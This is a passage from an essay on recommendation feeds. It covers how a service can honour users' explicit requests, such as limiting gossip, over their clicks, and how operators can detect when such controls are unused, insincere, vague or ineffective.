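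The service could ask users what they want instead of choosing between a request and the clicks that contradict it. If Ana opens most of the gossip she sees for a month, it might ask whether she still wants gossip to make up a quarter of what she sees. She would answer more impulsively at eleven at night with a gossip clip on the screen, so the service could ask in the morning and keep her request in force until she answers. Ben would benefit from an explanation along with the question, since he may have chosen his number because he was afraid of seeing too much. The service has to ask Carla in private, because a message about her interest in gossip on the family's screen would defeat the purpose of her request.

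Finally, the service can leave some viewing out of what it learns. This would let Ana watch gossip on a bad night without changing her later feeds, though it would remove one of her reasons for resisting it. Ben could follow a scandal without worrying about what the service recommends next. Carla needs a separate private profile, with its own history and recommendations, because an ordinary private mode would keep the service from learning which gossip she likes.

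### How direct requests can fail

The most common objection is that hardly anyone will use the controls. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 participants from seven major platforms and other organisations. It concludes that usage is often low, although the requests people do make agree well with surveys and measures of quality. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that about 29% of users on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou had reported a video or asked not to see such recommendations at least once. But the average user had watched 7,417 videos, so the 29% could include people who used these controls only once in several thousand videos.

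Most users never say what they want to see, but platforms can try to predict what they would have asked for. Meta (2022) trained a model to do this because explicit feedback gave it far fewer examples than likes. But people who use controls may want different things from those who don't, so Cunningham and colleagues see an advantage in surveying a random sample. Even then, one platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation and were a poor basis for overriding anyone's clicks. Making requests easier may help more. Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi, in *Who doesn’t like dinosaurs?*, redesigned the questions for new users and got more accurate recommendations with little effort from those users.

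To detect this problem, an operator should measure how many people have an active request, particularly among those who skip a lot of what they would normally open. It should also survey a random sample of people who have never used the controls. If everyone like Ana switches from steering to requests, their pooled clicks return to 80% and 40%, and the first feed for Eva, a newcomer, goes from 25% gossip back to 67%. The service should base her first feed on what similar people requested, or ask her.

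Another objection is that people ask for a more virtuous feed than they want. When Ana withholds a click, she gives up a clip she would have enjoyed, but she can type "no gossip" without giving up anything. The news experiment showed that people may feel better off with recommendations closer to their ideals but choose to read them less often. If Ana asks for no gossip and then leaves most of her feed unopened, the service could show her one sample evening's feed with no gossip and another that is a quarter gossip, and let her choose again. It should measure how much of a requested feed people open, how often they revise a request in the first weeks, and whether they say afterwards that the time was well spent. Low opening rates alone don't prove that a request was insincere.

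Requests can also be vague, sometimes on purpose. One of the Letterboxd users began with a detailed request and then decided, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want". When Ana writes "fewer celebrities", the service could reasonably keep or remove a documentary about a film star. Trattner recommends showing people how the system has interpreted their words and letting them correct it. The operator can then count the corrections. It can also ask people about a few items that the request let through and a few that it removed, because nobody would otherwise notice that the documentary was missing.

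Requests could also make feeds more alike. *What do you want to want?* (2022), a thesis, gave simulated users a way to tell the system how they wanted their tastes to change. Their tastes moved in the intended direction, but recommendations became less accurate and more uniform. An operator can check for this by comparing how much people's feeds overlap before and after they make requests.

The worst outcome is a control that people trust for a while and then find doesn't work, as Mozilla's volunteers did. They may go back to steering what the recommender learns about them, and trust the next control less. Trattner suggests checking whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears compared with a suitable baseline. The operator could get that baseline by delaying a random half of new "show less" requests by a few days and telling people about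 the delay. Repeated requests about the same topic, more logged-out viewing and more second accounts are also warning signs.

The earlier test for steering, a row of random items in which clicks don't count, can also show whether a control has made steering unnecessary. Before Ana has the control, she opens 80% of the gossip clips in that row and 20% of those in her ordinary feed. If the control works and she trusts it, the share she opens in her ordinary feed should rise towards 80% while gossip stays at a quarter of that feed. If she keeps refusing clips, she may not trust the control, may want something it doesn't offer, or may be refusing them out of habit.
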